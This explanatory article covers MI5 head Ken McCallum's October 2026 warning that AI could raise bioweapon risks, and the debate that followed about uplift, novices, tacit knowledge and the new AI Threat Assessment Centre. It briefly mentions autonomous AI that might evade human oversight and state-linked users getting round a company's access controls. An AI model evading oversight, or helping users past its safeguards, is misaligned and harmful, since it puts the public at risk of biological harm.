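# MI5's October 2026 warning about AI and biological weapons, and how experts responded

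## MI5, its annual threat update and the terms of the debate

On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the United Kingdom's domestic security service, gave a speech on threats to the country. He said the misuse of artificial intelligence that worried him most was its potential to "change the stakes" on biological weapons, a phrase CNA used in its headline, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). He added that this had not yet happened. Scientists and security specialists then disagreed in public about whom AI would help most. Some mainly feared that it would help terrorists with no scientific training, while others thought it would be more useful to governments and groups that already employ scientists. They also disagreed about how much information matters, since an attacker also needs skill and materials.

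### The Security Service and its head

MI5 is the common name of the Security Service. Section 1 of the *Security Service Act 1989* makes it responsible for protecting national security, in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage and the agents of foreign powers. It must also safeguard the country's economic well-being against threats from abroad and support the police against serious crime. Its officers investigate but leave arrests to the police. Two sister agencies focus on foreign intelligence. MI6 runs human sources overseas, and GCHQ intercepts communications. MI5 would be responsible for investigating a terrorist planning a biological attack in Britain, but it would mostly learn second-hand about a weapons laboratory run by a foreign government on its own soil. When MI5's head talks more about terrorists than about states, that may partly reflect this division of work.

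McCallum has been Director General since April 2020. According to *Director General of the Security Service (MI5) Ken McCallum*, the government's short official biography, he has a mathematics degree from Glasgow and spent his first ten years in the service on terrorism related to Northern Ireland. He later led its early work on cyber security and ran all counter-terrorism investigations around the 2012 London Olympics. He also led MI5's strategic response to the 2018 attempted assassination of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury. The attack used a nerve agent, which is a chemical rather than a biological weapon, and the British government held the Russian state responsible. McCallum has therefore dealt with both terrorists and hostile states, the two kinds of adversary in the later argument. He is not a biologist, and nothing in his career suggests that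 he would judge a laboratory question without advice.

### A speech, then questions

Most of MI5's work is secret, and the annual threat update is one of the few occasions on which its head describes it in public. On its web page *Threats and Advice*, MI5 promises such updates only "from time to time". But Director General Ken McCallum was already calling his update annual in November 2022, when he spoke to an invited audience at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters (*Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update*, 2022).

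McCallum reads a prepared text and then takes questions from journalists. The two parts deserve different weight because he can revise the text until the last days before he speaks, while his answers are less carefully worded. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reports that he changed the 2025 speech to include an attack on a Manchester synagogue and the collapse of a spying case concerning China. That same year, he told reporters that he was "frustrated" when opportunities to prosecute are lost, a word that isn't in the speech. News summaries tend to combine the speech and the answers. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), a Reuters summary of the October 2026 event, lists remarks from both without distinguishing between them.

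Some of the language also recurs. McCallum spoke of a "new era" in 2025 and again a year later, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026) notes. The tone of any one update is therefore a poor guide to whether anything has changed. A better guide is whether the update includes a threat that was absent the year before.

The intelligence behind the speech stays secret. The public gets totals, such as the 19 late-stage attack plots disrupted between the start of 2020 and October 2025, but rarely the evidence for them. Morning Star's *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an opinion piece in a socialist daily, complained that the evidence for that year's claims about Russia and Iran was too sensitive to share, and accused the security services of having publicised bogus evidence before. The concern does not depend on the paper's politics.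 MI5 gave false evidence to three courts in a legal battle with the BBC, and McCallum conceded in his 2025 speech that the courts had "justly criticised" the service. In MI5's defence, McCallum's post requires him to be politically impartial, and the agency would soon lose its sources if it published them.

The secrecy matters less than usual for the claim about AI and biology, because researchers outside government can measure what a chatbot can teach somebody and publish what they find. Only the authorities are in a position to know whether anybody in Britain has tried to use a chatbot to make a biological weapon, so outsiders have to decide whether to trust them on that.

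### What McCallum said about AI in 2025

McCallum gave his 2025 update on 16 October. Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. AI is the last risk he discusses, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China.

McCallum began the passage by saying that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, "weapons research" and reconnaissance of targets, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks. He then described MI5's own uses, such as picking out the one photograph with a gun in it from a large collection, or searching a mass of messages for the phrase that reveals an assassination plot.

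He then turned to what he called "the next frontier", autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He mentioned the risk of hype, said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as, on the whole, an optimist about technology. But he said that although AI might never "mean" us harm, it would be "reckless" to disregard the harm it could do. Holden (2025) ended his Reuters report with that line.

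The 2025 speech does not mention biological weapons, so that sentence should not be read as an early version of the 2026 warning. The word "reckless" comes from the passage on machines that escape control, which involves no malicious person. The closest the speech comes is "weapons research", an item in a list that could equally refer to knives or home-made explosives. In October 2026, McCallum named a particular weapon for the first time in this series of remarks on AI, and he ranked it above the other ways in which people might misuse the technology.

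### Biological weapons and the treaty against them

A biological weapon uses a living organism, a virus or a toxin (a poison that a living thing produces) to cause illness or death in people, animals or plants. The weapon also needs a way to reach its victims. Some of the diseases these weapons cause pass from person to person but many do not, so the possible harm ranges from a handful of poisonings to an epidemic that the weapon's makers could not stop. Experts who argue about "bioweapons" without saying which end of that range they mean can misunderstand each other.

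The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons, or equipment designed to deliver them. Using them in war was already illegal under the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Convention's ban depends on purpose and does not list forbidden organisms. A country may keep dangerous microbes of a type and in a quantity that it can justify for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making a vaccine, but the same microbes are illegal without that justification. A state programme to develop or keep biological weapons therefore breaches the treaty, however small it is. The Convention binds governments, but each member must also outlaw the same acts by private people at home, as Britain did in the Biological Weapons Act 1974. It set up no permanent inspectorate to visit laboratories and check that their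 purpose is what the government says it is.

It is hard to tell from outside what biological work is for, because much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve both beneficial research and weapons. Medicine has to study how a disease harms people in order to stop it, so the dangerous knowledge can't simply be removed from the subject. A Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that the information an AI system uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon", as reported in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026). The British government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) similarly says that robotic laboratories and cheaper, better synthesis of genetic material are speeding up work on diagnostics, treatments and vaccines, but warns that these advances also bring significant security risks.

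### Uplift, novices and tacit knowledge

Much of the argument is about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system compared with what they could do using ordinary sources such as the internet. A chatbot may answer an alarming question correctly and still give no uplift if the answer was on the first page of search results. Uplift also depends on what the user already knows, and would probably be larger for a novice than for an expert.

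In an invented example, 5 people in 100 complete a laboratory task using the internet alone, and 8 in 100 complete it when they also have an AI system. The uplift is three percentage points, or a 60 per cent increase. Both figures are correct, so a person can make the same result sound alarming or reassuring by choosing which one to cite.

How much an assistant improves the chance of finishing a project depends on which steps it helps with and how hard the others are. Suppose a project has four steps, and a beginner gets through each one half the time, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. An assistant that made one step certain would raise this to 1 in 8, and one that made all four certain would guarantee success. But if one step is out of the beginner's reach and the assistant can't help with it, the chance stays at zero, however good the help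 is with the other steps. This example is simplified, since people can retry a failed step or hire someone, but much of the experts' disagreement is about which of these cases we are in.

Researchers who measure uplift often recruit novices, people with no laboratory training in biology. A novice may be very clever and able to follow written instructions, but lack the practical knowledge to carry them out. Novices matter to a security service because they resemble many of the people it investigates. McCallum said in 2025 that his terrorism teams were mostly looking at individuals and small groups, no longer at large established networks, and that one in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests were of children under 17. Few people like that will have worked in a laboratory or know anybody who has. Study volunteers are still an imperfect stand-in for them, because they have neither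 their motive nor their need to hide.

A novice lacks both information and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A baker, for example, may be able to tell by touch that dough is ready but not be able to explain how. Laboratory work also requires a lot of tacit knowledge, so a written procedure can be complete and correct and still fail in the hands of someone who has never done it. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, an AI system that supplies text does little to remove it. It is still unclear whether an AI assistant that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong begins to do what a laboratory supervisor would do.

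### Chatbots and biological design tools

"AI" in this debate covers two kinds of software, and people who seem to contradict each other are sometimes talking about different ones. A general chatbot runs on a model trained mostly on text and can discuss biology, among many other subjects, in the user's own language. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences. If a user asks for a protein that binds to a certain target, the tool returns a candidate sequence, a string of letters that most people cannot interpret. Someone must then judge whether the candidate is any good, have the material made and test it in a laboratory.

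A chatbot is something like a tutor who has read everything, so the worry is mainly that it might bring beginners up to a level that trained people reached long ago. Design tools are a great help to specialists but not much use to anyone else, and the worry is that specialists might use them to make something that nobody could make before. Experts who think mostly of chatbots therefore tend to worry about terrorists, while those who think of design tools tend to worry about states and well-staffed groups. The two concerns overlap, because a frontier model can write the code that operates a design tool and explain the output to a user who couldn't otherwise understand it. Experts disagree about how far this makes up for a user's lack of training.

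### The AI Security Institute

Intelligence officers are good at finding out what people intend, but assessing what a new AI model can do takes machine-learning engineers, working biologists and, ideally, access to the model before its public release. In Britain that work falls to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It sits in the science and technology department, outside the intelligence agencies. In his 2025 speech, McCallum named it alongside MI5 and GCHQ among the organisations he expected to be thinking about where AI might lead.

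The institute has access that most academic critics lack. Radio Royal's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* reported that the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software, but shared it with a select group that included AISI. The institute confirmed the company's assessment. It also tests models on biology, and a week after McCallum's speech, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported the institute's findings alongside his warning.

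MI5 needs this sort of testing because an investigator may learn that a suspect has been asking a chatbot about disease without knowing whether the answers would help him. Test results are also of little use alone, because they can show that a model gives real help to beginners but not whether anyone in the country wants that help for a weapon. The new AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) inside MI5 is responsible for combining the two kinds of knowledge for the whole government.

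## What McCallum said in October 2026

McCallum's speech at Thames House on 13 October was mostly about hostile governments. He called Russia "aggressor number one" and said that MI5 now puts more resources into countering state threats than it did during the Cold War. According to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), he said state threats and terrorism make up roughly equal shares of MI5's operational work, which he called "a huge shift". He said AI could make both problems worse, and biological weapons were a small part of his remarks on AI.

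### The passage on AI

McCallum started with computer security. The French news agency AFP quoted him as saying that AI was "already supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders". AI helps both sides because a program that can find a weakness in software is useful to an attacker who wants to break in and to the owner who wants to repair it first. He added that AI can produce propaganda tailored to each recipient.

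McCallum then turned to terrorists. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance, meaning the study of a target before an attack, and their "attack methodologies". "Attack methodologies" is vague and could cover anything from the choice of a weapon to the timing of a journey. In 2025 he had said only that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI. "Caught" is stronger because it implies that MI5 identified particular people, though "seeking" leaves open whether AI helped them.

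He then said that AI-enabled drones added "a new twist". It's unclear whether he meant that MI5 has found terrorists working on such drones, or only that it expects to.

After discussing drones, McCallum turned to the misuse of AI that worried him most. According to Constantin, this was AI's "potential to change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons", which had not yet been realized.

In that sentence, "change the stakes" could mean that an attack becomes more likely, because more people can carry one out, or that an attack would do more harm. The words "existing or even new" allow for both. AI might help more people make a weapon that governments already know about, which is mostly a worry about chatbots and beginners, or it might help somebody make one that nobody has made before, which is mostly a worry about biological design tools and specialists. McCallum didn't choose between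 them, and the scientists who replied to him over the following days were partly arguing about which he should have meant.

Biological weapons could worry McCallum most because of the number of people one might kill, even if he thinks the chance of an attack is small and other threats are more likely. He gave no estimate of that chance.

McCallum also didn't name a culprit in his sentence on bioweapons. The best clue to whom he had in mind is a remark CNN reports directly after it, that actors of "comparatively low sophistication" may get a "capability uplift" from AI if governments fail to put effective "guardrails" around it. He presumably meant terrorists or small groups, since the description doesn't fit Russia's intelligence services. This puts McCallum closer to the experts who worry about beginners than to those who worry about states.

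But the remark is weaker evidence than it looks. McCallum said "may", made the claim conditional on governments failing to act, and didn't name a weapon. He could have been thinking of cyber attacks as much as of disease, since a chatbot that helps an unskilled hacker become competent also gives them a capability uplift.

McCallum also raised a concern separate from what people might do with the technology. He said that humans had no historical experience of facing an actor "smarter than we are".

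### What MI5 has seen and what it fears

McCallum described the cyber contest and terrorists' attempts to use AI as things MI5 had observed, and biological weapons as something he feared.

McCallum gave less detail even about the observed attempts to use AI than about other threats in the speech. He said that operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain. On Russia, he cited a man whom prosecutors had charged the month before with preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon. The public can follow that case through the courts and see whether the charge holds up. But McCallum didn't say how many terrorists had tried to use AI, which products they used, or whether any of them had got a useful answer. The claim that they tried is easy to believe, because terrorists use the same everyday software as everyone else. We learn little from it for the same reason, since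 a plotter who asks a chatbot for directions to a building might have managed almost as well with a map.

McCallum disclosed even less about biological weapons. He described no plot or case, gave no figures, and did not say when he expected the danger to arrive.

It is also unclear what exactly had "not happened yet". On the narrowest reading, nobody has succeeded in making a biological weapon with AI's help, which would be true even if several people had tried and failed. A broader reading is that today's AI systems can't yet give that kind of help, which outsiders can test. The broadest is that nobody has tried, which only MI5 and its partners could know. CNN paraphrases McCallum as saying that AI's potential to help make these weapons had not yet been realised, which fits the first or second reading. Constantin writes that the misuse had not happened, which comes closer to the third, since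 a failed attempt is arguably still misuse. The narrowest reading is the safest because the other two imply it.

McCallum's silence about cases doesn't show whether MI5 had any, either. He refused to give details of a suspected plot against RAF Fairford, an air base in Gloucestershire that American forces use, because the investigation was still going on. If MI5 were investigating someone for a biological plot, he would have had the same reason to keep quiet. He would also have said nothing if there were no case to mention.

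McCallum didn't say when he expected AI to give terrorists real help, so the speech alone gives no way of testing his warning, though it could still be right. If he had said within two years, critics could check in October 2028 whether he had been right. "Not yet" will still be true in 2028 if nothing has changed, and it will look prescient if AI has begun to help them.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

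McCallum's main practical announcement on AI was AITAC, the new centre inside MI5. According to Constantin, it draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency (which pursues serious and organised crime) and the National Cyber Security Centre (the part of GCHQ that helps organisations protect their computers). McCallum said AITAC's job was to "separate the bluster from the realities".

The centre follows a pattern MI5 has used before. After a series of attacks by al-Qaeda and its allies, the government set up the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre inside MI5 in 2003. Until then, departments had studied the same threats separately and could reach different conclusions. The new centre put analysts from the police, the intelligence agencies and several ministries in the same office, where they could see one another's information and write one assessment. It also sets the public national threat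 level for terrorism. McCallum said in October that a terrorist attack was "highly likely", the wording that defines "severe", the second highest of the five levels. MI5 later added a similar unit for threats from states, and AITAC is the third.

When asked how AITAC would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", according to Constantin, who cites Politico Europe. He suggested that without it, departments might offer ministers competing views. This could happen with biology. The science department could conclude from test results that a new model is a serious danger, while the police point out that they have never met a suspect who could work in a laboratory. Both could be right about the part they know, so a minister deciding whether to restrict the model needs somebody to put the two parts together.

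AITAC will do this through "all-source assessments" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). These combine secret intelligence, such as an agent's report or an intercepted message, with open information, such as published research.

An agreed view can still be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Britain's joint intelligence assessment was that the country had biological weapons, but inspectors who searched afterwards found no stockpiles. AITAC analysts who disagree with the majority will need a way to tell ministers, or the centre will remove useful doubt as well as confusion.

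The other reason is expertise. Of the three bodies Constantin lists, only AISI does any testing on biology. The list includes no public health agency or defence laboratory, whose staff would know best how hard it is to grow, handle and spread a dangerous organism. Khanna writes of "a range of bodies", so the full membership may well be wider. If it isn't, AITAC will be better at judging what information a model can provide than what a person could do with it.

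Outside reaction to the centre was friendly. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that creative initiatives like AITAC "make sense". As an example of the threat, she cited a news presenter in a helmet and combat fatigues, whom Islamic State supporters generated with AI after the 2024 attack on a concert hall in Russia. Such propaganda is a good reason to have the centre, but it has no bearing on whether AI will help anyone make a weapon. Pandith's complaints about the speech concerned other subjects, mainly the algorithms that she thinks draw teenagers into extremism.

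### How the headlines differed from the speech

News outlets gave very different impressions of what worried MI5. AP's *MI5 chief says Iran is targeting military sites* (2026) led on Iran and the suspected plot at RAF Fairford, and didn't mention AI in its headline. AFP put bioweapons in its headline, while CNN's headline was about AI in general. The year before, AP had put China in the headline and left AI until late in the story, as iNFOnews.ca's *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security* (2025) shows.

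Choosing what to put first is an ordinary part of editing, but there were also some changes of meaning, which are more serious.

The most important difference concerns who would carry out an attack. In its summary, published in Al-Monitor, Reuters wrote that the misuse McCallum feared most was by terrorists, who might use AI for making bioweapons "or even creating new pathogens". His sentence on changing the stakes mentions neither terrorists nor pathogens, and a new bioweapon could be built around a known organism. Reuters was also summarising his answers to journalists, so he may have said something closer to this there. But anyone who relies on the summary will think that McCallum took a firm side in the argument about terrorists and states, which his quoted words support only loosely.

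The short description that accompanies Khanna's article also presents attempted use as actual use. It states that terrorists "are already exploiting AI for attack capabilities", whereas Khanna writes in the article that MI5 has caught terrorists "seeking to exploit" it. The article's list of key points includes AI-enabled drones among the things that terrorists are already attempting to use, but McCallum's own phrase left it unclear whether they are.

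CNN's headline also used McCallum's word "supercharging" more broadly than he did. He applied it to the contest between hackers and the people who defend against them. The headline, in which AI "supercharges rising threats", leaves out the defenders and covers every threat he mentioned. But the article itself limits the word to some threats, "especially in cybersecurity", and makes clear that the danger from bioweapons lies in the future.

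AFP's headline, "AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons", was the closest to the speech on this point because it kept "could" and quoted McCallum's phrase. A week later EconoTimes ran a similar headline in which AI "could change" the biological weapons threat. Headlines have little room, but both left out McCallum's statement that this had not happened yet, which was what a worried reader most needed from his remarks on biological weapons.

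### Adler's criticism

Two days after the speech, the British opinion site UnHerd published a hostile response by Dominic Adler, who writes that he worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years. In *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, Adler (2026) compared the speech to "the script of a spy movie" and picked out the bioweapons as its most alarming part. He also suggested a motive, arguing that MI5's primary mission is to defend the state but also to ensure its own survival in a "cutthroat public spending environment".

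McCallum, like the head of any government agency, has an interest in making threats sound serious, but it is less clear how much that should count against this warning. An agency that wanted more money could pick a more persuasive danger than one that, by its own account, hasn't appeared. On the other hand, a danger with no date is convenient for a budget request, because no one can show that it has failed to arrive. The motive would explain the warning about equally well whether it was true or false, so finding out which it is requires looking at the evidence on AI and biology.

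Adler's headline makes a different complaint, that MI5 isn't ready. This is a little hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the speech was overdramatic, since it makes no sense to blame an agency for not preparing for a threat it made up. The two complaints are consistent if MI5 is focusing on exotic dangers and neglecting familiar ones.

Parts of the speech answer him. McCallum said that he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" in 30 years at MI5 and was "not easy to alarm". We have only his word for that, although his admission that the feared misuse hadn't happened gives it some support. AITAC is a better answer, because its job is to separate bluster from reality, and it could end up telling ministers that the danger is smaller than they think. According to Khanna, the intelligence agencies are also working with AISI to keep a "capability edge" over people who want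 to misuse AI.

None of this shows that Britain is prepared for a biological attack. AITAC will assess threats, but other bodies will have to notice the first unusual cases of an illness and treat the patients. MI5 can't do much about detection or treatment, so if the country is underprepared for either, the fault lies mostly with those bodies.

Adler wrote that the authorities disrupt most far-right plots because the plotters talk online, where investigators can find them early. People also ask chatbots for help online, so if he is right, a beginner who depends on an AI system at every step might be easier to catch than one who learned from books.

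### MI6's warning in Doha

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, gave a similar warning at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar. She had run MI6's technology branch before becoming its chief in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report, she said rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological and autonomous weapons, and to attack critical national infrastructure or the cryptography that protects the world economy. She thought AI might advance exponentially and that regulation and oversight could fall behind.

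Her list is longer than McCallum's, and she did not single out biological weapons. She also spoke more openly about governments, as one would expect from the head of a foreign intelligence service. She said MI6 was examining how AI is "being used and abused" by states as well as by rogue actors. But she linked developing the weapons to rogue actors, not states, so her speech gives only limited support to the experts who think states are the more immediate danger.

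The headlines again emphasised different risks. EconoTimes led with chemical weapons, while The Intellectualist (2026) led with loss of control in *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence*. The Intellectualist, a newsletter that draws on reporting by Sky News, adds that MI6 and its foreign partners are monitoring the risks from chemical and biological weapons, which does not imply that they have found a case.

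The two speeches are not independent confirmation of each other, because MI5 and MI6 share intelligence and the government has just set up a centre to make its departments agree about AI. Metreweli's warning shows that McCallum's view is not just his own, but it adds no public evidence that the view is correct.

Metreweli was more specific about what should happen next than McCallum, who had asked for guardrails. She called on AI developers to let outsiders test their systems and to make sure that people keep authority over major decisions. She also wanted crisis hotlines with China, arguing that no country can manage the risks alone when a model released in one place can create dangers in another. She said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement.

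## The case that AI could help terrorists

Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, very few know enough biology to make a weapon, and hardly anyone is in both groups. Biologists spend years training for careers in medicine or research, and most people who plan terrorist attacks have never worked in a laboratory. This separation has been an accidental defence. An AI system that taught biology to anyone who asked could weaken it, even if nobody became more malicious.

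Governments have relied on the separation too. *How to solve AI biosecurity* argues that the institutions responsible for preventing biological attacks have assumed that the necessary expertise is rare and slow to acquire. That assumption fits the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that they came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would be one of the rare people in both groups.

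The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a less clear example. It had money and members with science degrees, but it tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It later killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground. Someone worried about AI can say that a good adviser would have told the cult what it was doing wrong. A sceptic can answer that if a rich group with trained members failed, a lone beginner with a chatbot won't succeed.

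Part of the worry about AI is that it explains things better than a library does. Scientists write papers for other scientists, and a search engine is most useful to people who already know the right search terms. A chatbot can work out what a confused user meant and answer at his level, as many times as he asks.

AI can also correct a plotter's mistakes. People who teach themselves a difficult subject often can't tell which of their mistakes matter. A student would ask a supervisor, but a plotter who did that would risk being reported to the police.

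AI might also encourage a would-be terrorist to keep going. Many difficult projects end because the person gets stuck and discouraged, and a patient assistant could help prevent that. Uplift studies would tend to miss this effect, because a volunteer who has agreed to take part already has a reason to continue.

### What has to be true

For AI to make a biological attack by terrorists more likely in this way, five things have to be true:

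1. Some people want to carry out such an attack.
2. Lack of knowledge is what stops them.
3. An AI system gives them knowledge they couldn't have got from the internet.
4. Its safeguards fail often enough for them to get it.
5. They can get through the remaining steps.

Some people clearly want to commit mass murder, but it is less clear how many would choose disease. Most terrorist movements want supporters or territory, and an epidemic could kill the people they claim to fight for. That leaves mainly apocalyptic sects and individuals who hate everybody, although a weapon that doesn't spread from person to person might appeal more widely. Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "The day AI gives rise to bioweapons", 2026). But students, novelists and people testing the safeguards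 also ask such questions.

It is harder to judge whether a lack of knowledge is what stops terrorists. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Bergen (2026) writes that in the years after the September 2001 attacks terrorists experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality. He expects AI and synthetic biology to change this, partly because terrorists are often well educated. An engineer who joined a violent group might need only a tutor in an unfamiliar subject.

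But their education also complicates the argument, because well-educated terrorists have had libraries and the internet for more than two decades and have achieved very little with biology. Perhaps the specialist knowledge is much harder to pick up than it looks, so an AI tutor could make a large difference. Or perhaps something else held them back, such as a lack of practical skill or a preference for bombs. The history Bergen describes fits both explanations.

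Some of the evidence that AI offers more help than the internet comes from the AI companies themselves. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an earlier assessment and concluded that its models were approaching "high risk", meaning they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. Anthropic reported the following month that its model Claude Opus 4 had made people about two and a half times as good at relevant tasks. But doing well on a task in a trial is far from making a weapon, and the average can hide large differences between users. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* points out that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work, who is doing it and what they can already do. Beginners, the people this argument is about, may be the least able to use good advice.

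The best recent evidence on safeguards comes from a threat assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the company had disrupted five cases in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Scientists also run such experiments to learn how pandemics start. Anthropic wrote that "state actors of concern" are associated with such research and "routinely evade our access controls".

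This is good evidence that determined people can get past the controls. But these users were connected to states, and probably had more skill and money than the terrorists McCallum described. The company also said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat, and it did not claim that the users meant harm.

The fifth condition is the most disputed. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who worries more about states than terrorists, told the *Guardian* that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery all remain big barriers. People who fear terrorists more can accept this, because their argument requires only that a few of the people AI has taught overcome those barriers. They can add that future systems may also help with the practical work.

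### How much of this McCallum accepted

McCallum made only part of the argument. He thinks violent people want AI's help, since MI5 has caught some trying to get it, but he didn't say that any of them wanted a biological weapon.

CNN quoted him as saying that unsophisticated actors may gain capability. That makes sense only if they now lack something AI could give them. If he had biology in mind, the obvious candidate is knowledge. In his condition about guardrails, he describes the failure of safeguards as a danger to avoid, not an established fact.

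He did not say how a terrorist would get through the laboratory work or spread a disease. But if he was referring to terrorists, as Al-Monitor wrote in its summary, he must believe that some of them could eventually do both, because otherwise AI could not change the stakes for them.

This means he is claiming only that all five conditions could one day be true together. Showing that one of them is false today would not refute that claim, but it also gives little support to anyone who thinks an attack is close.

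### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack, 1 per cent of them have the knowledge, and 1 per cent of those get through every later step. Ten people then have the knowledge, and the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. If the same situation arose ten times, we would expect about one successful attack in total.

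Now suppose AI triples the share who have the knowledge, to 3 per cent. Thirty people then have it, and the expected number of successes rises to 0.3. If each person succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one success rises from just under 10 per cent to about 26 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the 20 newcomers are as good at the later steps as the original ten, which is doubtful. The original ten probably learned their biology in laboratories, where they also picked up practical skill, while the newcomers learned it from a chatbot. The result depends heavily on how much worse the newcomers are:

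| Invented case | People with the knowledge | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 0.1 |
| AI triples the number; newcomers do as well as the original ten | 30 | 0.3 |
| Newcomers get through the later steps a tenth as often | 30 | 0.12 |
| Newcomers never get through the later steps | 30 | 0.1 |
| Newcomers do as well, but safeguards stop nine in ten of them from learning | 12 | 0.12 |
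| AI also triples everyone's chance of getting through the later steps | 30 | 0.9 |

If the newcomers always fail at the later steps, AI does not raise the expected number, because a lack of knowledge was not what stopped them. If AI also helps with those steps, the expected number is nine times what it was without AI.

In every row of the table except the first, AI offers the same lesson to the same 20 people, but the result ranges from no change to a ninefold increase. Researchers therefore can't determine which row is closest to reality by testing how well a chatbot answers biology questions. They would have to watch beginners attempt practical work.

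The table also does not account for the possibility that AI would raise the starting number above 1,000 by encouraging some people who only fantasise about an attack to attempt one. Outsiders have no good way of estimating how many people this would add, and MI5 may not either.

### Inglesby and the warnings of September 2026

After McCallum's speech, the *Guardian*'s science editor, Ian Sample, asked experts how real the risk was, and the newspaper published the resulting explainer on 14 October. Constantin's account of it mentions Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, alongside Lentzos. EconoTimes reported that Inglesby also discussed the risk on the newspaper's *Science Weekly* podcast on 20 October.

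A month before the speech, he told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that the most powerful American models are "being reviewed for high-end national security risks". He was asking for checks, which would be reasonable even if the danger turned out to be small, so his remark shouldn't count as a prediction that terrorists will succeed.

Others went further that month. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, surveyed more than 100 national security experts. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70 per cent of them believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI makes it easier for less-skilled actors and states to develop such weapons, and they worried more about biological threats that could cause a pandemic than about chemical attacks.

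This is the clearest sign that the worry about beginners is common among people who work on security. But the 70 per cent includes both those who think the risk has already risen and those who only expect it to, so we can't tell how many would disagree with McCallum's "not yet". Expertise in national security is also different from laboratory experience, and laboratory work is the disputed step.

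Some of the warnings reached a wider public. GZERO Media's *Can AI place bioweapons in the hands of bad actors?* (2026) introduced a video clip with the warning that AI could give bad actors expertise "that once required years of specialized training". A few days later, on the outlet's podcast *Bioweapons, AI, and the end of the world*, Annie Jacobsen, whom GZERO Media describes as an investigative journalist, discussed why biological weapons may be an even greater risk than nuclear war. Her interview adds little evidence about what a beginner can do.

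According to Chivers, an AI safety expert told the *Financial Times* to expect "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", referring to the Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software. The comparison is a useful warning that a new model can suddenly do what earlier ones could not. It is less useful for judging what would follow, because a hacker can test an idea on a computer within seconds, whereas anyone working with living things has to obtain materials and wait for them to grow.

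Several of these warnings followed the same news, so they are less independent than they may appear. In August, a Stanford team reported using AI to design a synthetic virus. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) took AI-made viruses as its starting point, and Bettelheim and Owens also mentioned the Stanford work. However, the Stanford team were specialists and the AI they used was not a chatbot, so their result is better evidence of what trained people can do than of what terrorists could do.

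MIT Technology Review reported in September that while the heads of AI companies were warning about bioweapons, quite a few scientists considered existing measures sufficient.

### Small chances of very large harm

Someone can think a biological attack by terrorists is unlikely and still rank it as their greatest worry. If a successful attack in the invented example would kill 10,000 people, raising the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.3 would add 2,000 expected deaths, as many as 200 attacks that each kill ten people. The increase would be even larger if the disease could spread and kill far more people.

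Governments also have less chance to learn from biological attacks than from bombings. After a bombing, investigators can work out what happened and make the next one harder. A government that took the danger seriously only after the first successful biological attack might already be facing an epidemic. Guerra therefore wants several layers of defence in place before AI-enabled bioweapons become undeniably advanced or have been used successfully.

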